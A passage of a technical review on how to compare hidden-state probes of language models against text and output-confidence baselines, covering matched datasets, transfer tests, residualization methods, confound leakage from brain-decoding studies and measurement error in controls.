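The hidden states were more informative about whether the model would refuse to answer or confabulate, the study's term for confidently giving a wrong answer. The probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3 and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between test sets.

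Correctness probes can also do much better on other models and questions. On another dataset, PopQA, they beat a baseline of fairly simple text features by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 and 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B. A baseline that also accounted for how famous each person or place was might reduce both leads.

### Matched sets and transfer tests

Researchers can avoid much of this dilemma by choosing examples in which the suspected cues do not predict the label. The baseline's ability to detect those cues then matters less.

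Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built such a set to study what language models infer about a request before answering it. They labelled each request for whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. For each of 210 scenarios, they generated one request for each of the eight possible combinations of labels, so a scenario's topic could not predict any label. They kept all eight requests from a scenario in the same data split.

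Even with the topics matched, the text still carried information about the labels. Word counts, n-grams and a frozen sentence encoder called E5 got all three labels right for 83.3% to 86.0% of the test requests, compared with 92.5% to 94.8% for probes on four models. The researchers therefore added 220 requests with misleading wording. One is a question about how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests that the answer requires looking up live data, but the request contains the number.

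The probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the label that each misleading request was designed to obscure with 79.09% accuracy, compared with 61.82% to 62.27% for the three text baselines. It got all three labels right in 60.45% of cases, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the baselines. This is good evidence that the hidden states make information available that shallow features of the text do not.

The requests were meant to fool shallow readers, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary requests. The probe's accuracy on all three labels also fell by about 34 points from the main test, which suggests that it relied partly on the same cues. Choo and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned text reader, which might have closed the gap. Even then, the probes would show that a linear classifier can extract these labels before the model writes anything.

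Matching can solve the problem completely only if the text does not determine the label. If researchers randomly choose which half of a set of questions to include in a model's training data, no reader, however capable, can use the text alone to tell which half a question came from. *Excess Separability* recommends this method for detecting leaked test questions and describes two approximate alternatives. One is to commission a new set of questions that resembles the original. GSM1k, for example, matches the mathematics test GSM8K in how often people solve the questions, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. The other is to use a held-out part of the same training corpus. In both cases, researchers can check the matching with a text classifier, which should score close to chance if the matching is good.

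The text of a request determines whether it needs outside information. Matching the examples can therefore rule out only particular cues to this property. As long as some requests need outside information and others don't, a good enough reader could tell them apart from the text alone.

In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe and the text baseline each on one collection and tests them on another, where the cues from the first should no longer help. Garg's comparison for truth probes includes two successful transfers and two poor ones. All figures are accuracies, with chance at about 0.50.

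| Training statements | Test statements | Text baseline | Llama-2 13B probe | Llama-2 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the text baseline is wrong every time because the wording that made a statement true in training makes it false in the test. The 13B probe is also wrong almost every time, so it probably learned something about the order of the numbers instead of truth. In both successful transfers, the training data included statements together with their opposites, which stops the probe from relying on such a cue. Good transfer may therefore require some matching in the training data.

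When Barenholtz left each continent out of the training data in turn, every predictor of coordinates, including the probes on Llama-2, did worse than always guessing the average location of the missing places. This failure is hard to interpret, because a probe trained without African places has to extrapolate to coordinates outside its training range, and may fail at this even if the hidden states contain some kind of map.

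Passing a transfer test rules out only the cues that do not carry over to the new collection. The text baseline's score of 0.49 on translations is unsurprising, because statements comparing numbers share almost no vocabulary with statements about Spanish words. Other nuisance variables, such as how probable a statement is, could carry over. If a model assigns higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones in both collections, a probe could succeed by detecting those probabilities. A baseline built from the model's word probabilities would reveal this, whereas n-gram counts would miss it.

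## Controlling for what the model's output already shows

Output-side baselines can use word probabilities, the answer itself, or the confidence expressed in the output text. Comparing a probe with one of these baselines tests whether the hidden states reveal anything that the output does not already show.

Comparing a probe with the model's output confidence matters for monitoring because the model already computes output probabilities for every token, while a probe needs labelled examples, a choice of layer and access to the network's internals. If confidence alone finds as many wrong answers as the probe, there is little reason to install the probe. The hidden state could still encode correctness, even perfectly, but reading it would add nothing to a monitor if the model's confidence indicated correctness just as well.

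### Probes compared with confidence

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared hallucination probes with confidence measured from the models' token probabilities. Confidence had the higher AUROC in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B. The probe had a slightly higher AUROC on two much smaller models. The comparisons were tilted towards the probe because they used its best result from five token positions. Its remaining advantage was that it could give a warning before the model generated anything.

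*A Heckler in the Hidden State* made a similar comparison for diffusion language models, which write by filling in partly masked text over several steps. It ranked attempts at the same programming problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not raise the AUROC. For DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842. A score based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, reached 0.838, and another confidence score reached 0.798. The probe's lead is therefore 0.004 or 0.044, depending on the baseline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe reached 0.677, while the probability of the finished program reached 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems and has no usable confidence intervals, so more data could easily reverse the order.

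The result can also depend on the metric and on whether the confidence scores are recalibrated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with output confidence on calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Before any adjustment, the probes matched or beat the output-based signals on both. After Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from scores to probabilities, the output-based signals generally had the lower calibration error, while a linear probe kept the best Brier score. Because a probe is trained on correctness labels, comparing it with raw confidence gives it an advantage unrelated to hidden states.

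*Confidence Without Cause* avoided this problem by fitting its entropy baseline to the same labels as the probe. Its physics problems come in families of four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail can change the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. The probe beat word frequencies and far outperformed a classifier trained on the model's written reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.760 against 0.599. But its lead of 0.033 over fitted entropy had a 95% interval of −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be noticeably worse than entropy or much better. The probe had a slightly better Brier score, but it missed more of the sensitive families than entropy did (71.4% against 64.3%) when both methods wrongly flagged 10% of the stable ones.

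The label in this study depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer in each of the four versions, so a baseline given those probabilities would have an AUROC of 1. Entropy is a more sensible baseline, because a monitor can compute it without knowing the correct answer.

### Removing confidence from the score

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael measured what a probe can predict about a model's errors after accounting for the model's confidence, instead of comparing two scores. The measure of error is the model's loss on each token, which is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Confident predictions usually have a low loss, so a probe that detects only confidence will also predict loss.

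The method first removes confidence from the training labels. A linear regression predicts each token's loss from *p*, the probability of the model's top prediction, and ‖*h*‖, the length of the hidden-state vector. The residual is the part of the loss that the regression cannot predict:

residual = loss − (*a* + *bp* + *c*‖*h*‖)

A token gets the label 1 if its residual is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive residual means the model did worse on the token than its confidence would suggest. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict these labels from a single layer.

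Carmichael removed the effect of confidence again in the evaluation by calculating the partial Spearman correlation between the probe's scores and the losses, controlling for *p* and ‖*h*‖. This is the partial correlation after all four variables are converted to ranks.

| Variables controlled for | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
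| Confidence and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| A nonlinear function of confidence and vector length | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Confidence, vector length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and vector length removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Most of the raw correlation therefore reflected information already visible in the output.

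Carmichael treated entropy as an extra check, but there is a good case for making it a standard control. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its expected loss on a token is the sum of −*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ over all possible tokens, which is the entropy. Entropy is then the best prediction of the loss that can be made from the output. Adding it lowers the correlation for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.103, below Carmichael's detection limit of 0.15. Carmichael set that limit for the standard controls, so the result does not prove that the signal is absent, but adding one more number from the output could move this model from a clear success to a near failure.

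A stricter control uses a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state. Carmichael controlled for this network's prediction as well as confidence and vector length. A positive correlation after this control means the probed layer contains information about the loss that the network did not extract from the final layer. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.140, about half its value under the standard controls.

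For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the stricter control left 0.137, more than the 0.103 that remained after controlling for entropy. The final hidden state determines the entropy, so a good enough network should have removed at least about as much as the entropy control did. Making the network up to eight times wider did not change the result, which suggests its size was not the problem. The result still shows only that this network failed to extract the information, not that the output lacks it.

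With the standard controls, the correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. The stricter control reduced these to 0.144 and 0.031. The two models differ in both architecture and training, so we cannot tell from this comparison what caused the gap. The Pythia models offer a better test because they share a training procedure and nearly the same data. Three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer scored 0.100 to 0.106, while six with other shapes scored 0.208 to 0.382. One of the low-scoring models had reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of the signal while its predictions kept improving.

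### Checking for circularity

Carmichael used the same variables to build the labels and to score the probe, so the procedure might produce a correlation by itself. Six checks address this concern:

- Fitting the label regression on separate documents changed the correlation by at most 0.017 in four models.
- Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as its length, had correlations of −0.110 to −0.002 with the loss after the same controls.
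- The same method gave only 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, so it does not produce a strong signal in every model.
- Training the probe on web text instead of Wikipedia articles gave −0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Probes with random weights scored near zero.
- Ten probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, while the real probe scored 0.292.

These six checks make it very unlikely that the method creates a correlation where none exists. They don't test whether the correlation comes from parts of the output that confidence and vector length don't capture. This is a general risk of removing a nuisance variable by regression. A probe that partly detected entropy could pass all six checks. The last row of the table shows a more direct test, in which the correlation fell substantially in all three models.

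The web-text check also shows that a score near zero may mean the probe failed to learn. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia reached 0.191 on the web text, so a signal was present, but a probe trained on the web text did not detect it. The result for Llama 3.2 3B therefore calls for some caution, although a nonlinear probe also reached only 0.102 on that model.

So far, the remaining signal has been of little use for catching errors. Carmichael let the probe and confidence each flag 20% of tokens, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Random flags would catch a fifth of the errors that confidence misses, or 13.0% of all errors, so the probe's advantage was 1.9 percentage points. On three question-answering tasks with three models, the errors that only the probe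 caught mostly made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. Carmichael did not calculate the random rate for these tasks, so the probe may have done no better than chance on them.

### Using more of the output

A monitor can usually see much more than confidence and entropy. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined five blocks of information:

- the identity of the answer, such as the letter the model chose
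- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, plus stated confidence on one task
- the prompt.

The researchers trained one logistic regression per block to predict whether the response is wrong, and another to combine the five predictions. To measure the gain from hidden states, they added a linear probe's prediction as a sixth input to the combining regression and changed nothing else.

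They tested two models on cybersecurity questions. In the open recall task, a model had to name a catalogue entry from its description, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. In the multiple-choice task, a response counted as wrong if the model chose an incorrect option. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and task | Five blocks | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
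|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's multiple-choice gain is clearly above 0.02, the tolerance the researchers fixed in advance. The hidden states predict errors best on open recall, where the gains are smallest. The researchers improved the probe by turning each identifier into a statement that it exists and probing that statement instead. This raised the score from Qwen's hidden states alone to 0.9780, but raised the gain only to 0.0043.

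The baseline did so well on open recall partly because the identifier alone can predict the answer. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.9826. Identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier could memorize which ones were invented. Li and colleagues could not estimate how well the method works on new identifiers. Hidden states might add more there, because the baseline could no longer use memorized identifiers.

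The gains also look more alike when measured as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. They are 14% for both models on open recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. An absolute gain of 0.004 is therefore weak evidence that hidden states are less informative about invented identifiers than about wrong options.

Llama's gain was larger partly because the multiple-choice baseline used only the text of the chosen option, while Llama's responses usually included an explanation too. Adding the full response raised the baseline to 0.7689 and cut the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, with a 95% interval of 0.0264 to 0.0515. About a third of the original gain had therefore come from information available in the response. Qwen's responses were usually just a letter, so its gain hardly changed.

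Removing information from the baseline had a much larger effect. Without token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A large gain can therefore reflect a poor baseline, so a study should also report the scores used to calculate it.

### When the output carries the same information

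A small gain is harder to interpret when the claim concerns what a model represents. A model computes its output from its hidden states, so the output may carry the very information under study. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe the relationship with an inequality. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores (logits) that the model computes from R for the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Then

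H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows X. Turning R into scores can lose information about the correct answer, and keeping only the top answer can lose more. The final hidden state therefore has the most to add when the baseline is the chosen answer, and less when the baseline includes all the scores. It has nothing to add to a baseline that already extracts everything in R.

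Their counterexample shows how much this choice can matter. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is R = Z, and the scores are S = (0, Z − 2). A softmax turns the scores into the confidence in the last column.

| Correct answer | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Chosen answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |

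In a simple example, a model always chooses 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on its hidden state finds the correct answer every time, but the correct answer can also be read from the second of the model's output scores, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model loses the answer when it produces its output. The hidden state adds one bit of information about the correct answer beyond the chosen answer, but none beyond the scores. A monitor could catch every error by flagging outputs with confidence below 0.8.

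Controlling for the model's output matters in studies that report how often a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In an earlier study by Ravulapalli and colleagues, a probe did so in 73% of gpt-oss-20B's errors. The model's chosen answer has zero accuracy on these cases by definition, so a probe can easily beat it. Testing whether the output lacks the information requires a second decoder, trained on the model's output scores.

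Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B. The model read six pairs of names and tasks, then had to recall the task for one name. On the model's 193 errors at the end of training, the log losses of the two decoders differed by 0.007 in favour of the scores (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). However, the hidden-state decoder was right in 14.0% of these cases and the score decoder in 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks would give 16.7%. Neither decoder did well enough for their similar losses to show that the output retains the information.

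The inequality does not apply to a probe at one position in a middle layer, because later attention layers can bring in information from other positions, so the output may contain more information about the answer than the probed state does. The middle layer may also hold information that later layers discard. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work that found information in hidden states beyond what the next-token predictions contain.

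Researchers can also reverse the comparison and test what the output adds to the hidden states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gave a grammaticality probe both the hidden states and the probability that the model assigned to each sentence. Adding the probability improved the probe very little, and a linear regression could recover much of the probability from the hidden states. This suggests that the hidden states already contain most of the information that sentence probability provides about grammaticality. These results don't show how much the hidden states would add to the probability.

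### A control that no probe can beat

Controlling for the output is sometimes certain to remove the signal. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences of letters from artificial processes. Each process switches between several unobserved modes and emits a letter at every step. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each mode given the letters so far. These probabilities are called the belief state, and linear probes recovered them from the models' hidden states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

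The probes might have succeeded only because the models represent the probabilities of the next letter, which are a linear function of the belief state. The researchers therefore tested how well the correct next-letter probabilities predict the belief state. In a family of processes called Mess3, this function is reversible, so the next-letter probabilities predict the belief state with an R² of 1, and no probe could beat this control even on a model that tracked the belief state perfectly.

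The function from belief states to next-letter probabilities is not always reversible. With three modes and two letters, for example, one number specifies the next-letter probabilities but the belief state needs two, so many belief states lead to the same prediction. The probes beat the control in Wing and Strata, two families of processes where the next-letter probabilities did not determine the belief state. The results for another family, Arch, were mixed. A study limited to Mess3 that required probes to beat the output would have found no evidence of belief states because of the process, not the model.

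Carmichael's results allow a similar reading. A correlation near zero after controlling for confidence could mean that a model's hidden states contain little information about its errors. It could also mean that they do contain such information but the model's confidence already reflects most of it, which would be good news for anyone who monitors only the output.

### Claims that the control can defeat

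If a probe only ties with a baseline computed from the model's output, that is strong evidence against the claim that a monitor needs hidden states, as long as the confidence interval is narrow and the output is available in time. A probe on the last token of the prompt can be used to stop a model before it answers, so the probabilities of the finished answer come too late to be a fair baseline. Entropy at the same token is a fair baseline because it is available before the model writes anything.

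A tie between the probe and the baseline can also count against the claim that hidden states contain an answer that the output does not reveal. For this, the baseline must include the model's scores for all the possible answers, because they can contain information that is missing from the chosen answer alone. Both the probe and the baseline must also work well enough for a difference to show.

When an output baseline matches a probe, that does not rule out that the hidden state encodes the property, or that the network computed it or uses it. For example, if a network computes whether a statement is true and then outputs the answer, a good output baseline will match the probe. Testing for use requires other evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state encoded in the hidden states with a different one, the models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief state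 implies. This is evidence of use that a comparison with the output could not have provided, although the researchers caution that the shift may be due to the part of the belief state that determines the next-letter probabilities.

Beating the baseline rules out only the explanation that the probe relies solely on output information that the baseline contains and uses. A probe that beats a confidence baseline may still be detecting the question's difficulty from its wording, so Li and colleagues included the prompt among their five blocks.

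## How the adjustment is computed

Two researchers who both control for prompt length, measured in tokens, can still get different results from the same hidden states if they adjust for it differently. One might remove length from the hidden states before training a probe, while the other adds the hidden states to a model that already includes length as a predictor. Some common fitting choices can also create a false signal or hide a real one.

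### Four ways to adjust

In the formulas below, H is the hidden state, Y is the property to predict, and B contains the nuisance variables and a constant. The coefficients β, γ and δ come from ordinary linear regressions on B.

**Residualizing the hidden states** removes from each dimension whatever the nuisance variables predict. For dimension *j*,

H̃ⱼ = Hⱼ − Bβⱼ, where βⱼ = (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀHⱼ

The researcher then trains the probe on H̃ instead of H.

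**Residualizing the target** leaves the hidden states as they are and trains the probe to predict

Ỹ = Y − Bγ

Carmichael built the labels for the error probes this way.

**A partial correlation** makes the adjustment after training. If *s* is the score of a probe trained on H, the result is

correlation(*s* − Bδ, Y − Bγ)

**Adding the hidden states to a baseline model** gives the gain over the baseline,

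Perf([B;H]) − Perf(B)

In a constructed example with one nuisance variable *b*, one hidden dimension *h* and a target *y*, the correlation is 0.8 between *h* and *b*, 0.6 between *b* and *y*, and 0.72 between *h* and *y*. If *h* were related to *y* only through *b*, the correlation between *h* and *y* would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. All four methods start from the excess, 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24, but scale it differently.

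| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (R²) | 0.72² | 0.52 |
| Residualized hidden state (R²) | 0.24² / (1 − 0.8²) | 0.16 |
| Residualized target (R²) | 0.24² / (1 − 0.6²) | 0.09 |
| Partial correlation, squared | 0.24² / [(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)] | 0.25 |
| Gain in R² | 0.24² / (1 − 0.8²) | 0.16 |

If the excess were zero, every method would give zero, so they agree on whether the hidden state adds anything but not on how much. Residualizing the hidden states and measuring the gain give the same number for any number of dimensions, if the probe is a least-squares regression and R² is measured on the data used to fit it. The partial correlation divides the same 0.16 by the 0.64 of the variance that *b* leaves unexplained, which gives 0.25. The residualized target gives a lower figure because the probe's input still contains *b*, which now acts as noise. If the probe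 could recover *b* from another hidden dimension, it could cancel that noise and would also reach 0.25.

Most probing studies use held-out data, penalties on large weights and scores such as AUROC, so even the exact match becomes approximate. The methods also rest on different assumptions. Residualizing the hidden states assumes that each dimension depends linearly on the nuisance variables. Residualizing the target assumes that the target does, which is rarely true of a yes-or-no label. A partial correlation assumes that both the target and the probe's score do, and it describes a probe that could lower its training loss by using the nuisance variables. Computing the gain doesn't require linearity if the baseline model is nonlinear, but that model has to extract what it can from B, and the combined model has to be able to use B equally well.

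*Confounds in neuroimaging*, which discusses predicting personal traits from brain scans, says that giving a decoder the confounds as extra features is counterproductive, because the decoder is not supposed to use them. This is a good objection to reporting the combined score alone, but it does not apply to the gain, which is the combined score minus the score from the confounds alone.

### What linear residualization leaves behind

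Suppose that prompts come in three equally common lengths, and let *b* be a prompt's length in hundreds of tokens above the shortest, so that *b* is 0, 1 or 3. One hidden dimension stores only *b*². The target is *b* itself, so all the information about it in the hidden state is nuisance information. The best linear prediction of *b*² from *b* is (22*b* − 6)/7.

| Length *b* | Hidden dimension *b*² | Linear prediction | Residual |
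|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6/7 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 16/7 | −9/7 |
| 3 | 9 | 60/7 | 3/7 |

The residuals are uncorrelated with length, so a linear probe trained on them has an R² of 0. But each length still has its own residual, so a nonlinear probe can learn which residual belongs to which length and reach an R² of 1. A researcher who trusted the residualization would conclude that the hidden state predicts the target perfectly for reasons unrelated to length.

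The linear probe fails here only because the target is a linear function of length. If the target were length squared, a linear probe on the same residuals would have an R² of about 0.05.

Regressing the hidden dimension on both *b* and *b*² would remove everything. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* takes this approach with brain scans, and its confounds include age² and the product of sex and age. A fixed list of terms can still miss other nonlinear effects. In this example, measuring the gain avoids the problem if the baseline uses the same nonlinear model as the probe. Length alone then predicts the target perfectly, so the gain is zero.

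### Prompt length and code correctness

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, residualized hidden states on prompt length. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 40.1% of its first attempts. A linear probe used the model's hidden state at the last prompt token, before it had written any code, to predict whether the attempt would pass. To adjust for prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a separate regression on it for each of the 2,560 hidden dimensions, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the predicted values from the hidden states. Di Cicco repeated the analysis on 50 random splits.

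| Input to the predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.881 |
| Hidden states residualized on prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Di Cicco treats 0.657 as the score that the residualized probe must exceed to show a signal beyond length. This is stricter than necessary, because if the residualization worked, any score reliably above 0.5 would show such a signal. The comparison is more useful for checking whether the residuals still contain length information. Three nonlinear models given only the prompt length scored 0.642 to 0.657, so even a probe that recovered length perfectly from the residuals should score about 0.66, and leftover length therefore cannot explain the residualized probe's score of 0.842.

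The study rules out length as the explanation, but not difficulty. Di Cicco did not adjust for whether a task was easy, medium or hard, so the probe may partly be detecting difficulty. If harder tasks have longer prompts, removing length also removes some of what the hidden states contain about difficulty, so the drop of 0.039 would not measure the contribution of length alone. The residualized probe's lead of 0.185 over length doesn't show how much the hidden states would improve predictions based on length, because Di Cicco did not test a model that combined the two.

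### What brain decoding learned

Neuroscientists have used these adjustments for longer, because classifiers trained on brain scans also pick up nuisance information. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone gave an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right.)

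Regressing brain size out of every feature, using all 217 people, pushed performance significantly below chance in many of the analyses. This happened because the regression brought the features' correlations with the target closer to zero than chance alone would. If a feature has no correlation with the target across the whole dataset, a positive correlation in the training data tends to go with a negative one in the test data, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%.

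Snoek and colleagues removed the bias by fitting the regression on the training data in each fold and applying its coefficients to the test data. Performance was then lower than without adjustment but still above chance. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this method estimated performance on new data better. Di Cicco used the same procedure.

The bias may have affected published conclusions. In one study, regressing out reaction time eliminated the evidence that brain activity reveals which rule a person is following. A follow-up study adjusted for reaction time earlier, when estimating the activity patterns, and found such evidence in many brain regions. Snoek and colleagues suggest that whole-dataset regression could explain the first study's result.

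They also tested balancing by discarding people until brain size was almost uncorrelated with gender. This removed 40% to 46% of the sample, yet performance often rose. A simulation chosen to make the effect visible showed that balancing had made the test easier by removing many of the cases the classifier got wrong. The original classifier had been wrong on 75% of the discarded cases but only 20% of the retained ones, and balancing raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801.

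The same could happen in a probing study that drops examples until correct and incorrect answers have similar lengths. Snoek and colleagues also warn about samples balanced before data collection, but they tested only discarding data afterwards. The problem is less likely to affect the matched requests in Choo and colleagues' study, because the researchers generated a request for every combination of labels instead of selecting from an unbalanced collection.

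The 2019 journal version of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* concludes that, of the methods tested, only regression within folds appeared to control for confounds properly. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that even this method can fail badly with nonlinear models by adding information about the confound to the features.

Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and its average is 0.50 among people with depression and 0.52 among people without it. The feature is almost useless for predicting who has depression. Regressing out depression subtracts each group's average, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 for people with depression and −0.52 and 0.48 for people without it. Each value now occurs in only one group, so it identifies the group perfectly. A decision tree can separate the groups with three thresholds, but a linear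 model cannot.

Hamdan and colleagues found leakage in a real diagnostic task, detecting attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. Removing the effects of age, sex, education and a depression score from the features raised it to 0.86, and removing only the effect of the depression score raised it to 0.91. The researchers then shuffled each feature across people before the removal, which destroyed any information the features held about ADHD. The AUROC was still 0.84, so a high score was possible without any information from speech.

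These speech features were continuous, so the leak could not come from features with only a few possible values. Hamdan and colleagues attribute it to skewed and otherwise non-normal distributions. In a simulation with 100 skewed noise features, removing the confound produced an R² of 0.23. The effect grew with the number of features, which is a reason for caution with hidden states, since they have thousands of dimensions. The researchers found no leakage with linear models, so Di Cicco's linear probe is at much lower risk than a nonlinear one.

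A higher score after confound removal can come from leakage or from a signal that the confound had masked. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a small rise to leakage, partly because its confounds were strongly related to the targets. The shuffling test provides more direct evidence, although it can miss leaks that depend on how a feature and the confound vary together. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, it missed a leak that raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42, because the shuffled features gave an R² of only −0.01.

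### Nuisance variables measured with error

Even a perfectly computed adjustment removes only what the researcher measured. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, the correlation was still statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings.

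The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature and the rest was random error. The effect of such error on the earlier example is easy to calculate. Suppose *h* is related to *y* only through *b*, so their correlation is 0.48 and the excess should be zero. If the measurement of *b* has reliability α, its correlations with *h* and *y* both shrink by a factor of √α, and the adjustment subtracts only 0.48α. The excess is then

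0.48 − 0.48α = 0.48(1 − α)

This excess is 0.29 with a reliability of 0.4, and still 0.10 with a reliability of 0.8. All four methods use it, so switching between them does not help.

Collecting more data makes false positives more likely, because a larger sample makes the leftover correlation easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive 25% of the time when there are 30,000 observations, the correlations are only 0.2 and the reliability is 0.8. Probing studies that treat each token as an observation can easily have that many.

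A token count measures prompt length exactly, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. Di Cicco's adjustment is therefore convincing for length and weak for difficulty, even though length and difficulty are probably related. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can account for measurement error explicitly. Researchers can also use these models to find out how reliable a measurement would have to be for their conclusion to hold.

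### When compression removes the baseline

Measuring the gain can also fail because of how the features are preprocessed. In earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin joined the hidden states and a few surface features, such as the answer's length and token confidence, into one vector. Kirin then compressed this vector with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many features with a smaller number of combinations that capture as much of their variance as possible. A logistic regression made the prediction from the compressed vector.

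The hidden states had 24,576 dimensions, from three layers on four passes through the network. Kirin had standardized the features, so each had the same variance, and the handful of surface features accounted for almost none of the total variance. PCA ignores the target, so it made no difference how well those features predicted correctness. In the first 170 questions, they received 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on the hidden states alone.

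The error is visible in the scores. In one test on 680 logic questions, the surface features had an AUROC of 0.652, the hidden states 0.763 and the combination also 0.763. The reported gain of 0.111 was therefore just the hidden states' score minus the baseline's, which is the subtraction that conditional probing was meant to replace. This kind of error usually understates the gain, because a working combined probe could also have used what the surface features added. If the baseline were stronger than the hidden states, the gain could even be negative. Kirin fixed the error by compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards.

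### When the correction is noisier than the result

A correction estimated from data has its own uncertainty, and a significance test that leaves out that uncertainty can be badly misleading. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports this problem in its own test for leaked benchmark questions.

Braun first considered subtracting the accuracy of a baseline built from nuisance features from the probe's accuracy. In simulations with no contamination, the result depended on how many features the baseline had. As their number rose from 96 to 1,200, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, because a larger set of features is harder to learn from. The gap between the two accuracies therefore grew, and the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 98.8%.

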